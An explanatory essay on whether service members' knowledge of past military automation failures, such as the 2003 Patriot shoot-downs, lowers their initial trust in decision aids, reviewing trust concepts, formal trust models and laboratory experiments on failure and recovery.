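# Military experience, past automation failures and operators' trust in automation

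## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action or a classification, which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use decision aids to tell friendly units from hostile ones, plan routes, allocate supplies and decide which casualties to treat first. Some failures of military automation have been fatal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down allied aircraft. The military calls killing or attacking one's own or allied forces by mistake fratricide. The question is whether people with military experience, because they know of failures like these, start out trusting automated aids less than civilians do.

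Suppose the Army gives a route-planning aid to a sergeant who knows about the Patriot shoot-downs. The aid picks roads for supply convoys and shares no software, sensors or manufacturer with Patriot. Does she trust it less on the first morning than a civilian dispatcher would, and should she? Psychologists can find out whether she does, but whether she should depends on how good the route planner is and how much we can infer about it from Patriot's failures.

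### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from the review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The sergeant doesn't need to trust the planner if she can see that the road is clear, or if a blocked road would have no consequences for anyone.

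Reliance is what the operator does, such as sending the convoy down the road that the aid picked. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The sergeant believes that the planner uses last week's maps, so she trusts it little and intends to plan by hand. But six convoys have to leave before noon, and she has no time to draw six routes. She therefore relies completely on the planner's routes, although she trusts it no more than before.

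*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports in its summary of the research that operators with a very high workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they distrust it. Daly (2002) tested the link between trust and use in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, by varying people's workload and their trust in the automation in a simulated command post. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, but his results suggest that a heavy workload weakened the connection. An operator may also trust an aid but leave it switched off because setting it up takes too long.

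Researchers measure different things under the name of trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measures into questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals such as skin conductance. Of two studies of cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, one used a questionnaire and the other measured behaviour. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2017), cadets read short stories about people using everyday devices and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the character should trust the device. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), cadets identified a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers recorded whether the cadets changed their answer. The same cadet could give low ratings to the devices in the stories and still follow the algorithm's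 advice about the target.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Suppose the route planner picks a safe road 90 times in 100. A civilian dispatcher who expects 99 safe roads in 100 overtrusts it, and a sergeant who expects 88 slightly distrusts it. The sergeant trusts it less but is better calibrated. The dispatcher's error may be common. Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and that this trust erodes quickly once they see an error. A finding that soldiers start with less trust than civilians would therefore not show which group is better calibrated.

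It also leaves open whether the sergeant has good reasons. Patriot's record is evidence about the route planner to the extent that the same causes could affect both. Perhaps the same Army office tested both systems and its testing is poor, or perhaps both display guesses as though they were facts. If they share no such cause, she is trusting the planner less because of another machine's mistakes, and any improvement in her calibration is luck.

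Lee and See add two finer terms. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a good aid and a bad one almost equally. Specificity is how narrow the object of trust is. A soldier with high functional specificity might trust Patriot's radar but distrust its classification of targets, while one with low specificity has a single level of trust for the whole system, or conceivably for all computerized equipment.

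### Relying too much and too little

Engineers use "misuse" to mean inappropriate reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean the rejection of a capable system. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

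Two newer terms apply similar ideas to systems that give advice. Automation bias is over-reliance on an aid. Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, where the user acts on wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgement, even when the algorithm is more reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research finding that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise, which would make algorithm aversion a particular worry in war.

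Low trust and algorithm aversion are easy to confuse. A sergeant who checks every route against the map, whether it came from the planner or from a lieutenant, is cautious about advice in general. A study can show that she is averse to algorithms only if it offers her the same advice from both sources, which is why Kahn and colleagues included a human analyst. They also point out that a person free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms. She may use the aid when its use is warranted.

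Military history holds deadly examples of both errors. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. An officer who knows about both Patriot and the *Vincennes* has reason to doubt both the machine and herself, so it isn't obvious whether her knowledge of history should make her trust automation more or less.

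### Where trust comes from before the first use

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, also called *Trust in automation*, covered 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the workload and the risk. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Part of it forms before the operator uses the system, from its reputation and what the operator has read or heard, and part forms during use.

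Initial trust, the trust an operator has in a system before using it, thus draws on all three layers. The system's track record, meaning the successes and failures the operator knows of, belongs to learned trust. For a soldier about to join a Patriot crew, the shoot-downs are part of that record. The route planner has no record yet, so Patriot can affect her trust in the planner in only two ways. The shoot-downs may have lowered her trust in machines generally, which is a change of disposition, or she may put the planner and Patriot in one category and judge the planner by that category. Lee and See call the second kind of judgement analogical. They regard trust based on category membership as fragile, since it can collapse when the category turns out to be wrong.

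How an operator came to know about a failure may matter as much as what she knows. She may have lived through it, as a member of a crew that fired or a squadron that lost an aircraft. She may have studied it in training, with an instructor who explained what went wrong and what crews should do differently. Or she may only have heard about it. A recruit who is eighteen in 2026 was born about five years after the Patriot shoot-downs and can know of them only from training or from hearing about them.

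Reports can change behaviour. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (2016) later tested description directly, by varying whether people sorting fraudulent emails with an automated assistant received information about its actual reliability. Unlike rumour, training can explain when a system fails. Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that trust can develop where a fault is regular enough to work around. Students might therefore be more willing to use Patriot after a good course on the Patriot shoot-downs than after reading a newspaper story about them.

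### Four claims and their rivals

The idea that past failures make service members wary bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Service members trust automation less than civilians do. To test this, researchers have to give both groups the same aid and the same task.
- Knowledge of past failures is the cause. This needs people who are alike in other respects and differ in what they know, for example soldiers whom an experimenter assigns at random to read about Patriot or about something neutral.
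- The distrust spills over. Spillover is a change of trust in one system caused by the performance of another, so a test needs at least two systems.
- The distrust lasts. Here researchers have to measure trust repeatedly, preferably after the system has improved. Trust inertia is the tendency of trust to stay near its earlier level after performance has changed. Disuse can prolong it, because an operator who leaves the planner switched off never sees it do well.

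Comparing soldiers' trust in automation with civilians' can't by itself establish whether past failures affect trust. A difference could have other causes, and military life might raise trust while knowledge of accidents lowers it, leaving no overall difference. Pak and colleagues predicted that cadets would trust automation more than civilian students would, because cadets are disciplined, follow rules and may be used to treating automation as a teammate. Kahn and colleagues predicted less algorithm aversion among cadets than among the public.

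If service members differ from civilians in their trust in automation, military experience is only one of several possible explanations. The most obvious alternative is age. In the *Leading the Convoy* experiment, people chose a convoy route after receiving conflicting advice from a human and an automated tool. The experiment compared 29 special operations members, whose average age was 38, with 126 undergraduates, whose average age was 19.

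Expertise is harder to handle because it can raise or lower trust. Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. But Hobbs and colleagues note that people may trust a system less at first if they are experts in the job it has taken over. The two findings are consistent if familiarity with automation raises trust while confidence in one's own skill lowers the need for it. Lee and See also cite a study of a car navigation aid, in which errors reduced trust more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A sergeant who has driven the supply road for a year may reject the planner because of that experience, without thinking of Patriot.

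Perceived risk is how dangerous or costly a person judges a situation to be, while risk tolerance is how much risk a person or organisation will accept for a given gain. Soldiers might see less danger than students do in the same simulated convoy, as the special operations members in *Leading the Convoy* did, or they might see the same danger and accept more of it. Either could change how much they rely on an aid without changing their opinion of it.

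The last items on the list are training and organisation. West Point teaches cadets about artificial intelligence and its responsible use, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that this training produced the pattern they found. An armed force also decides who may override an aid, how long an operator has to do so and who takes the blame. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. An operator who leaves a system in manual mode because of a standing order looks the same as one who does so out of distrust.

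### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models calculate what present trust should be if past failures affect it according to a stated rule, but only data can show whether people follow that rule. Laboratory experiments can establish a cause, because the experimenter decides who sees the failure. Their weaknesses are the participants and the setting. Pak and colleagues complain that studies meant to apply to the military have often used college students for convenience. Lee and See warn that judgements formed through long experience and dealings with colleagues may not carry over from the laboratory to the workplace.

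Comparisons of soldiers with civilians test the claimed difference directly, but they provide much less evidence about its cause, because people don't join armies at random. Surveys reach people who seldom take part in laboratory experiments, including senior officers, though a survey that asks only for opinions measures trust rather than reliance. Accident investigations document what crews did when lives depended on it, in more detail than any experiment. But investigators know the outcome before they start, and they rarely have a similar crew that made the right decision for comparison. Field studies follow people who use real equipment in their jobs, sometimes for years, and offer the best chance of seeing whether distrust lasts. The software, crews and orders also change over those years, so it is hard to tell which of them changed operators' trust.

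## Models of how past failures carry into present trust

Suppose the sergeant's route planner sends a convoy to a washed-out bridge on Monday and picks good roads for the rest of the week. A formal model of trust is a rule for calculating how much Monday's failure still affects the sergeant's trust on Friday. Some rules are equations fitted to the trust people reported in experiments. Others are derived from probability theory and give the trust a careful reasoner would have. None of the models below covers a soldier who has read about Patriot, but they can show what would have to be true for an old failure to lower trust in a new system, and how long the effect would last.

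### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early fitted equation for trust in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Their participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the task in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each one automatically or by hand. They completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. The ratings rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after the faults.

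Lee and Moray then looked for an equation that would reproduce the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed, give it as:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.062(0.210) P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.740(0.400) F(t−1)

- T is trust on the ten-point scale, t is the current trial and t−1 is the trial before it.
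- P is performance, from 0 to 100. Lee and Moray measured it as the plant's output divided by its input.
- F is the size of the fault. A faulty pump departed from its setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent, and these sizes enter the equation as the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The full version also has a random term for whatever the other terms leave out.

The first coefficient means that 57 per cent of the previous trial's trust carries over directly. Each extra point of performance adds 0.062 to trust, so a ten-point fall lowers trust by about 0.6. A 35 per cent fault lowers trust by 4 × 0.740, or almost three points, on the trial where the fault happens. The two remaining terms adjust for the previous trial's fault and performance, which have already affected T(t−1).

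These adjustments greatly affect how long a fault lowers trust. With performance held steady, a 35 per cent fault that lasts for one trial lowers trust by 2.96 points on that trial, 0.50 on the next, 0.29 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth. If the fault persists, the loss grows to about 4.1 points. A real fault also cuts the plant's output, which deepens the loss and makes it last somewhat longer. In the equation, trust therefore drops sharply, recovers quickly but only partly once the pump works again, and takes several trials to regain the small amount still lost.

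That fits Lee and Moray's own fairly modest conclusion about inertia. In his doctoral thesis under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reported that the effects of transient and continuous faults on trust spread over several trials. Moray told Raeth and Reising that going back more than one trial did not improve the equation's fit. The two statements are compatible because a fault from two trials ago still affects current trust, but only through its effect on trust in the trial in between.

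Initial trust can enter this equation only as a starting value, and its effect fades quickly. If two operators start two points apart and then see the same results, the gap is 1.1 points after one trial and 0.1 after five. Each trial lasted six minutes, so the difference would be almost gone in half an hour. If soldiers' trust worked this way, a route planner's bad reputation would have very little effect after their first morning using it.

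There are good reasons not to rely on this model. The participants were inexperienced, and they had encountered the faults themselves rather than heard about them. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) object that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a linear sum of these terms, and that it may not apply outside the experiment. Under steady, fault-free performance of 100, the equation would also bring trust to 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. According to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, a 2021 attempt to repeat a related pasteuriser study by Muir and Moray produced data inconsistent with the original. That was a different experiment from Lee and Moray's, but the failure is a reason for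 caution about results from this kind of task.

In 1994 Lee and Moray published another equation, which predicts use of automation rather than trust in it. It predicts how much of the work an operator gives to the automation from how much she gave it on the previous trial, the difference between her trust and her confidence in her own skill, and a personal bias for or against automation. Because past use affects present use, an operator may stay in manual mode out of habit after her trust has recovered. A model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers in Lee's thesis. In a further experiment, the personal biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. If knowing about Patriot has turned a soldier against machines in general, the effect would appear in the bias term, and nothing in the equation makes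 that bias fade with use.

### How quickly a gap in trust closes

A simpler equation makes the role of inertia easier to see:

T(t) = φT(t−1) + (1−φ)P(t)

Here T and P are on the same scale, and φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old trust carries over. Trust equals the latest performance when φ is 0 and hardly changes when φ is close to 1. If the planner's performance changes and then stays at its new level, the gap between trust and performance is multiplied by φ on every trial, so half of it closes in ln(0.5)/ln(φ) trials. That takes about 6.6 trials with φ = 0.9 and about 1.2 with φ = 0.57. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 0.9 is invented and the 0.57 comes from Lee and Moray, whose equation has other terms.

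Gao and Lee published a model with this form, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review. It uses the operator's belief about what the automation can do instead of the automation's raw performance. A matching equation tracks her confidence in her own manual control, and she prefers the automation when her trust exceeds her self-confidence. Using belief lets the model account for disuse, since performance she never sees can't change her belief. However, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. A sergeant who distrusts the planner but leaves it running might collect evidence about it faster than a trusting colleague would.

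Akash and colleagues, in another of the models in the review, add an "expectation bias" that stays constant throughout an interaction and keeps pulling trust towards itself, so the effect of the starting point doesn't fade. Suppose that experience has three times the weight of the bias, and that the aid performs at 90 per cent. An operator with a bias of 90 settles at a trust level of 90. One with a bias of 50 settles at 80 and stays there however long she uses the aid. Models with and without this constant bias predict the same initial trust, so researchers can't distinguish them by measuring trust only at the start. They would have to measure it again after both groups had used the same aid for a while.

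Raeth and Reising replaced the previous trial's values with a weighted average of a longer history and simulated a three-hour ground-attack mission. Their "experienced" pilot gave older events gradually declining weights, while their "inexperienced" pilot reacted mostly to recent ones. In a run with seven faults, the experienced pilot's trust fell to 19 per cent of the maximum and the inexperienced pilot's to 14 per cent, but the inexperienced pilot was back at 90 per cent about 17 minutes sooner. Veterans may lose less trust after faults and also take longer to regain it, but the simulation can't establish this, because both pilots were sets of weights that Raeth and Reising chose and no people flew the mission.

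### A track record as a Bayesian prior

Fitted equations describe how trust changes. To work out how it should change, we can treat the aid's track record as evidence of how often it will be right. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a person believes before seeing new evidence. A convenient prior here is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b act like counts of past successes and failures. The expected reliability is a/(a + b). Each new success adds 1 to a, and each new failure adds 1 to b.

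Say that the civilian dispatcher has the prior Beta(8,2). He expects the route planner to be right 80 per cent of the time, as though he had already seen eight successes and two failures. The sergeant starts from the same place but adds four failures that she remembers from older military systems. She holds Beta(8,6) and expects 57 per cent. If the planner then picks 16 good routes in a row, she holds Beta(24,6) and has reached 80 per cent, while the dispatcher holds Beta(24,2) and stands at 92. (All of these numbers are made up for illustration.)

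An aid that is 80 per cent reliable has a less than 3 per cent chance of sixteen straight successes. More typically, she would see about 80 good routes in the first hundred, after which she would expect 77 per cent reliability and the dispatcher would expect 80. How far four failures lower her trust depends on how much other evidence she has. An operator with Beta(80,20) also expects 80 per cent, but four more failures lower that only to 77. Somebody who has spent years around aids that mostly worked should therefore be less affected by a few bad stories than a recruit.

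Guo and Yang built a model of trust on this distribution. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain it, a success adds w_s to the first number, a failure adds w_f to the second, and the mean of the distribution is the predicted trust. Both amounts equal 1 in the example above, but Guo and Yang let them vary from person to person and assumed that bad experiences weigh more heavily than good ones. Their model predicted trust ratings from an earlier experiment better than either Lee and Moray's equation or a model by Xu and Dudek that also uses a person's interventions to infer trust.

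This is some evidence that people's trust behaves like a weighted count, but it doesn't show that their weights are reasonable. If a failure counts twice as much as a success and the planner picks a good road nine times in ten, trust settles at about 82 per cent rather than 90 for both the dispatcher and the sergeant. Yang and colleagues found in a later experiment that failures moved trust more than successes, so this kind of error may be common, but it would affect anyone who uses the aid, not just people who know its history.

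Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model also treat old failures differently. In the equation, a fault's effect shrinks by a fixed proportion with each trial. In the Beta model, a failure keeps its full weight and matters less only as other evidence accumulates. If every later trial succeeds, the initial gap of 23 points between the sergeant and the dispatcher takes about 19 trials to halve, and about 35 more to halve again. A bad reputation therefore persists more easily in the Beta model, but in both models only evidence from use weakens it.

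### When lower initial trust is a sound inference

The sergeant's four failures came from other machines, so she probably shouldn't count them in full. She could instead count each one as a fraction of a new failure. The table applies different weights to the same four failures and keeps everything else the same.

| Weight of each old failure | Prior | Expected reliability | Straight successes needed to reach 80% |
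|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(8,2) | 80% | 0 |
| 0.25 | Beta(8,3) | 73% | 4 |
| 0.5 | Beta(8,4) | 67% | 8 |
| 1 | Beta(8,6) | 57% | 16 |
| 2 | Beta(8,10) | 44% | 32 |

A weight of 1 is right if the aid is the same system, unchanged, doing the same job, and a weight near 0 is right if the two systems share no cause of failure. Most real cases fall in between, and the system's name is a poor guide to the right weight. If engineers found and removed the cause of a failure, that failure is weak evidence about even the same machine. The Beta model can't represent a repair because it assumes that the automation's ability stays constant, a limitation Guo and Yang acknowledge. The model also treats failures as independent, but if all four had the same cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

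Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Itoh and Tanaka in which an operator has a separate level of trust for each operating condition, from easy to difficult. A classification error in a crowded sky may be good evidence of how the system will behave in another crowded sky but poor evidence of how it will behave in a quiet one.

The last row of the table is hard to justify as an estimate of reliability, because there is no reason to count one failure as two. But people can reach an estimate that low, or lower, without double-counting if they remember the failures and forget the successes. Suppose the sergeant's four failures came from forty uses of the older systems, and the other 36 went well. If she counted all forty in full, she would hold Beta(44,6) and expect 88 per cent, which is more than the dispatcher expects. At half weight she would expect 87 per cent. Knowing the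 full record would therefore have raised her trust instead of lowering it to 57 per cent.

This seems to me the weakest point in the case for distrust based on well-known accidents.

Accidents lead to inquiries, lectures and news stories, but uneventful days don't. An operator can correct for this imbalance by asking how often the system was used without incident. Sometimes the answer is unavailable, because the figures are secret or because successes are hard to recognise, as when an air-defence system correctly leaves an aircraft alone. The operator then has reason to be unsure of the system's reliability, but not to think it is low.

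The harm a failure does is a good reason for the sergeant to give it extra weight when deciding whether to use the planner, but a bad reason to do so when judging how reliable the planner is. Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory, another model in the review, represents these two judgements separately. It compares automatic with manual control by combining the weight a person gives each possible fault with how good or bad the outcome would be. Suppose a wrong route is 100 times as bad as the work of planning by hand, and that her own routes are always safe. Even if she expects the planner to be right 95 per cent of the time, relying on it is on average five times as bad as planning by hand, so she should plan by hand even though she thinks the planner is fairly reliable.

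An experimenter who saw only the operator's behaviour might conclude that she had given the old failures too much weight. A questionnaire might not show whether she had, because trust as Lee and See define it involves vulnerability, and a low rating could reflect what she stands to lose. To find out whether her inference is sound, researchers would have to ask her how often she expects the planner to be right and compare her answer with its actual record.

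### Hysteresis and talk within teams

In the models so far, two operators with the same trust today respond in much the same way to the same success tomorrow, or differ only because their trust rests on different amounts of evidence. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that how an operator reached her present trust also matters. They compare this to hysteresis in magnetised iron, which keeps some of its magnetism after the surrounding magnetic field weakens. The same field can therefore go with different levels of magnetism, depending on what happened earlier.

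In the proposal, each use of a system either meets the operator's expectations or disappoints them, and these results accumulate. Trust falls more steeply than it rises, and the two curves form a loop with calibrated trust at the top and distrust at the bottom. The longer an operator has been at either end, the more it takes to change her trust. If a crew has long distrusted a system, a run of good performance may not raise the crew's trust at first. Operators also cannot return to their starting point, because their first uses of a system permanently change what they expect of it.

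If this is right, a bad start would do lasting damage. But Unrein and colleagues offer the model without data of their own or equations for calculating how long the resistance lasts. They also assume that the operator has to keep working with the system, and that her trust changes as she interacts with it rather than as time passes. It isn't clear that ten years of hearing about a system she never uses would produce any of this inertia. What she has heard would more naturally alter the first part of the curve, where they suggest a person's general tendency to trust matters.

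Raeth and Reising also suggest that after enough failures a pilot may stop trusting the automation altogether, and that any recovery of trust from that point may be slower or never complete. Their equation does not include this effect.

These models all describe one operator at a time, but a young soldier has to learn about an old accident from other people. The closest formal account of this is the simulation in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (Renata and Lee, 2026), in which each team member's trust depends on conversations with teammates as well as individual experience with the automation. The simulated teammates' trust did not converge to similar values, which Renata and Lee report is consistent with data from human subjects. Small disturbances could lead to quite different final levels of trust, both within a team and between teams.

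Two missile batteries could have the same equipment and know about the same accidents, yet come to trust the equipment to very different degrees, perhaps because of who spoke up after an early fault. A survey that averaged over the whole force could therefore miss a battery that had given up on the system, and a visit to that battery alone could wrongly suggest that the whole force had. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs and shared displays of the automation's performance to keep a team's trust in line with what the system can do.

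### From trials to decades

Renata and Lee, who are interested in long missions such as deep space exploration, point out that studies of trust in teams typically last only hours or days. Lee and Moray's sixty trials add up to about six hours. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues attach timescales to Hoff and Bashir's three layers: seconds or minutes for situational trust, hours or days for learned trust, and years or decades for dispositional trust. They place Lee and Moray's model on the scale of hours or days. A soldier's view of machines in 2026, so far as it reflects what happened in 2003, belongs on the scale of years or decades.

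A value of φ is meaningful only for the interval at which it was estimated, so inertia over trials is not evidence of inertia over decades. With six-minute trials, φ = 0.57 closes half of a gap in trust in a little over seven minutes. The same value would close half the gap in 15 seconds if each step were twelve seconds, as in Raeth and Reising's simulated mission, and in about 15 months if each step were a year. Only the six-minute calculation has data behind it, and Raeth and Reising acknowledge that their results would be more accurate at the original interval.

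A past failure would also have to affect trust through a different process over two decades than over sixty trials, where the person who saw the fault is the one whose trust changes. In two decades, crews leave, engineers alter the software, and the people who remember the failure teach others who don't. Distrust could survive all of that if instructors kept passing it on, or vanish within a few years if they stopped, whatever the value of φ for any single operator.

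## Laboratory experiments on failure, reputation and recovery

To find out how failures affect trust, experimenters make an automated aid fail on purpose and ask people to rate their trust before and after. They can also decide who hears about an aid's failures in advance, and whether people go on to use the aid that failed or a different one. Most participants have been students or paid volunteers, but researchers have also tested US Army drone operators, Army aviators and fighter pilots.

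### How much one failure costs

Yang and colleagues had 75 participants, whose average age was 23, rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 memory trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each trial they saw two pictures and had to pick the one they had seen before. They answered from memory, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and then marked their trust on a line from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

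| Own first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In the pairs of rows that differ only in the aid's advice, a failure moved trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as a success, so participants needed about three good recommendations to make up for a bad one. The difference is medium by the usual conventions, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.62 to 0.66.

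This may not be the overreaction it appears to be, because a careful reasoner could produce much the same numbers. If someone gives successes and failures equal weight and expects the aid to be right 75 per cent of the time, then in the Beta model a failure lowers her expectation three times as much as a success raises it, because failures surprise her more.

The ratings after the last trial are more suggestive. Trust averaged 57 in the group whose aid was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 in the 80 per cent group and 82 in the 90 per cent group. If these averages are treated as probabilities, they fit a rule in which a failure counts for between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This is only a rough guide, because the top of the rating scale meant complete trust, which isn't the same as expecting the aid always to be right.

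Trust also varied with the outcome of the aid's mistakes. When participants had been right at first and the aid gave them bad advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they ended up right, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, and its effect was fairly small (d = 0.36). Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so the two sets of trials may also have differed in other ways, such as how sure people were of their memory. If the bias is real, a misclassification that kills an aircrew will lower trust more than an identical one that somebody catches in time.

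Trust may also depend on the kind of error. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a US Army report by Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), cites a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann suggesting that operators trust an aid less when it gets a case wrong that they consider easy. Someone who reads about a fratricide already knows that the aircraft was friendly, so the error may look easier to avoid than it was for the crew, and the reader may judge the machine more harshly than its operators do.

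Even rare failures can have a large effect on trust. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in which people managed several tasks at once with an automated aid that succeeded 20 times and failed once or twice. The participants rated their trust five times, and their ratings dropped sharply after the failures.

### When trust comes back

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator that steered and kept its speed automatically while they watched YouTube videos. On one of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 several times during the drives. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent when the swerves came early in the drive and by 35 per cent when they came late, a difference that could easily be due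 to chance.

Among the 20 drivers who had the early swerves, trust was rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended and recovered fully within the remaining ten minutes or so. The drivers looked back at the videos even sooner. Unrein and colleagues, who compared trust to magnetised iron, proposed that operators cannot return to their original level of trust after a disappointment. These drivers did, at least as measured on a seven-point scale. But they had distrusted the car for only a few minutes, and the proposed resistance to regaining trust grows the longer an operator has distrusted a system.

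*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* reports an experiment on the signals that automated vehicles display to pedestrians. Average trust in the signals was 4.75 before use, rose to 5.32 after they had worked properly, and fell to 4.04, below its starting point, after some of them malfunctioned. Participants gave the last rating straight after the malfunctions, so it does not show how long the drop would have lasted.

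In an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, described in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues showed people images made up of two colours in almost equal amounts and asked which colour was dominant. An aid recommended an answer. For one group its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials, and for another it fell from 100 to 50. Trust fell in both groups. According to an informal account by the university's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, trust kept falling even after the aid had begun to get every answer right.

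The researchers suggest that participants decided early on that the aid was useless and stopped checking it. They received no feedback on their answers, so nothing alerted them to the improvement. But their scores rose as the aid improved, which is hard to explain if they were ignoring its advice. They seem to have kept using the aid while trusting it less and less.

To measure directly how much people used the advice, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had them answer first, see the advice and then decide whether to switch. The 80 people whose results they analysed were recruited online and again received no feedback. This time trust stayed flat in both groups. Use of the advice drifted upwards with the improving aid and downwards with the deteriorating one. The difference between the two trends was statistically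 significant, though neither trend was significant by itself.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability, which suggests that lack of feedback had not been the obstacle. People who began with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with a poor one, even when the reliable aid had become no better than chance. The reported statistics appear to treat repeated ratings from the same person as independent, so the gap between the groups is less certain than it looks.

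Trust followed a different pattern in each of these three versions of almost the same task. It fell in both groups in one version, stayed level in both in another, and stayed level with a gap between the groups in the third. Trust did not rise in any version as the aid improved. The improvement was less visible than in the driving study. It is easy to see that a car has stopped swerving, but an aid that gets ten percentage points better every 50 trials may improve without anybody noticing. A route planner that improves through a series of small software updates would be more like the Dalhousie aid.

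People also differ in how their trust changes, which averages don't show. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into types by these changes and presents a decision tree that predicts a person's type from personal characteristics with 70 per cent accuracy. If some of those characteristics are more common among people who join or stay in an army, soldiers could regain trust faster or more slowly than civilians even if they knew nothing about past accidents.

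### What people learn before they use an aid

The participants in these experiments saw the aid fail. Telling people about an aid's errors beforehand can instead raise their trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 70 members of a university community, with an average age of 20, looked for naval mines in sonar images. An automated system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the mine-free images in one block of 100 trials and on 24 per cent in another. The researchers adjusted the number of missed mines so that the system was right 83 per cent of the time in both blocks.

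A randomly chosen half of the participants heard the false-alarm rate before each block, and they reported more trust in the system than the other half did. Knowing the rate accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The false-alarm rate itself made no significant difference to trust. However, the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the system raised more false alarms, while the informed group's answers stayed steady.

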